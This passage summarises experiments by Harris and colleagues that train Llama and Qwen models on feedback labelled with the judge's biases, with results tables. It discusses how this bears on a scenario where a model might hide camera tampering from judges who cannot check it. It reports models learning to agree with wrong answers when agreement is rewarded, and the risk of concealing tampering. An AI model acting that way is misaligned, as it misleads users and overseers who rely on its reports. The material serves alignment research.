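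Harris and colleagues used political writing in their first experiment. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote responses from four viewpoints, ranging from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. The researchers trained one version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 6,300 examples with labels naming the viewpoint. For comparison, they trained one version without labels and another with the labels in random order. They then tested the labelled models with a new label, "UNBIASED", on 1,350 pairs of prompts that asked for opposite political positions. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether the model had treated both sides equally.

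| Model | Even-handed responses |
|---|---|
| Correct labels | 64.8% |
| No labels | 49.8% |
| Random labels | 49.4% |
| No training | 82.0% |

The labels undid part of the damage from the biased examples, but the original model was still much more even-handed and also refused more often. Harris and colleagues are cautious about the size of the gain because the model that judged the responses is closely related to the one that wrote the training examples.

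In the second experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct checked users' answers to one-digit additions. Half the answers were wrong. Rejecting a wrong answer earned 1 point, and accepting one earned s points. The value of s represented how much the judge liked agreement and varied from 0.5 to 1.5. The label gave s as a percentage of its maximum, so the training labels ranged from 33 to 100 percent. The researchers then tested the model with a label of 0 percent, using nine training runs for each version.

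| Model | Wrongly accepted an answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 21.6% | 73.8% |
| No labels | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Random labels | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| No training | 47.4% | 52.6% |

The accuracy figures suggest that the first column is a share of all the problems. If so, the three comparison models accepted nearly every wrong answer. Correct labels made a large difference on average, but the model learned to use them in only six of the nine runs. In the other three, it still tended to agree, as the original model did.

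The reward formula makes this result less surprising. The correct answer earned the most whenever s was below 1, which was half the time. A model trained with correct labels could learn when this was the case and extend the pattern to a label of 0 percent. Without useful labels, accepting a wrong answer earned 1 point on average, the same as rejecting it, so the reward gave the model no incentive to check the sum.

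The reward also depended on whether the user's answer was right, and nobody could calculate such a reward in the vault case. The experiment shows that a model can extrapolate from labelled feedback, but not that it will reveal something its judges could never check. Harris and colleagues acknowledge that their labels might describe the feedback inaccurately and that a model might ignore a description of a judge it considers implausible. A model told that its judge sees everything in the vault might report what it knows or what people would expect such a judge to say.

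A closer test would use a judge who is really fooled by the camera and would label that judge's limits accurately. The researchers would know about the tampering but keep that knowledge out of the reward. They would then check whether describing a better judge made the model report the tampering.
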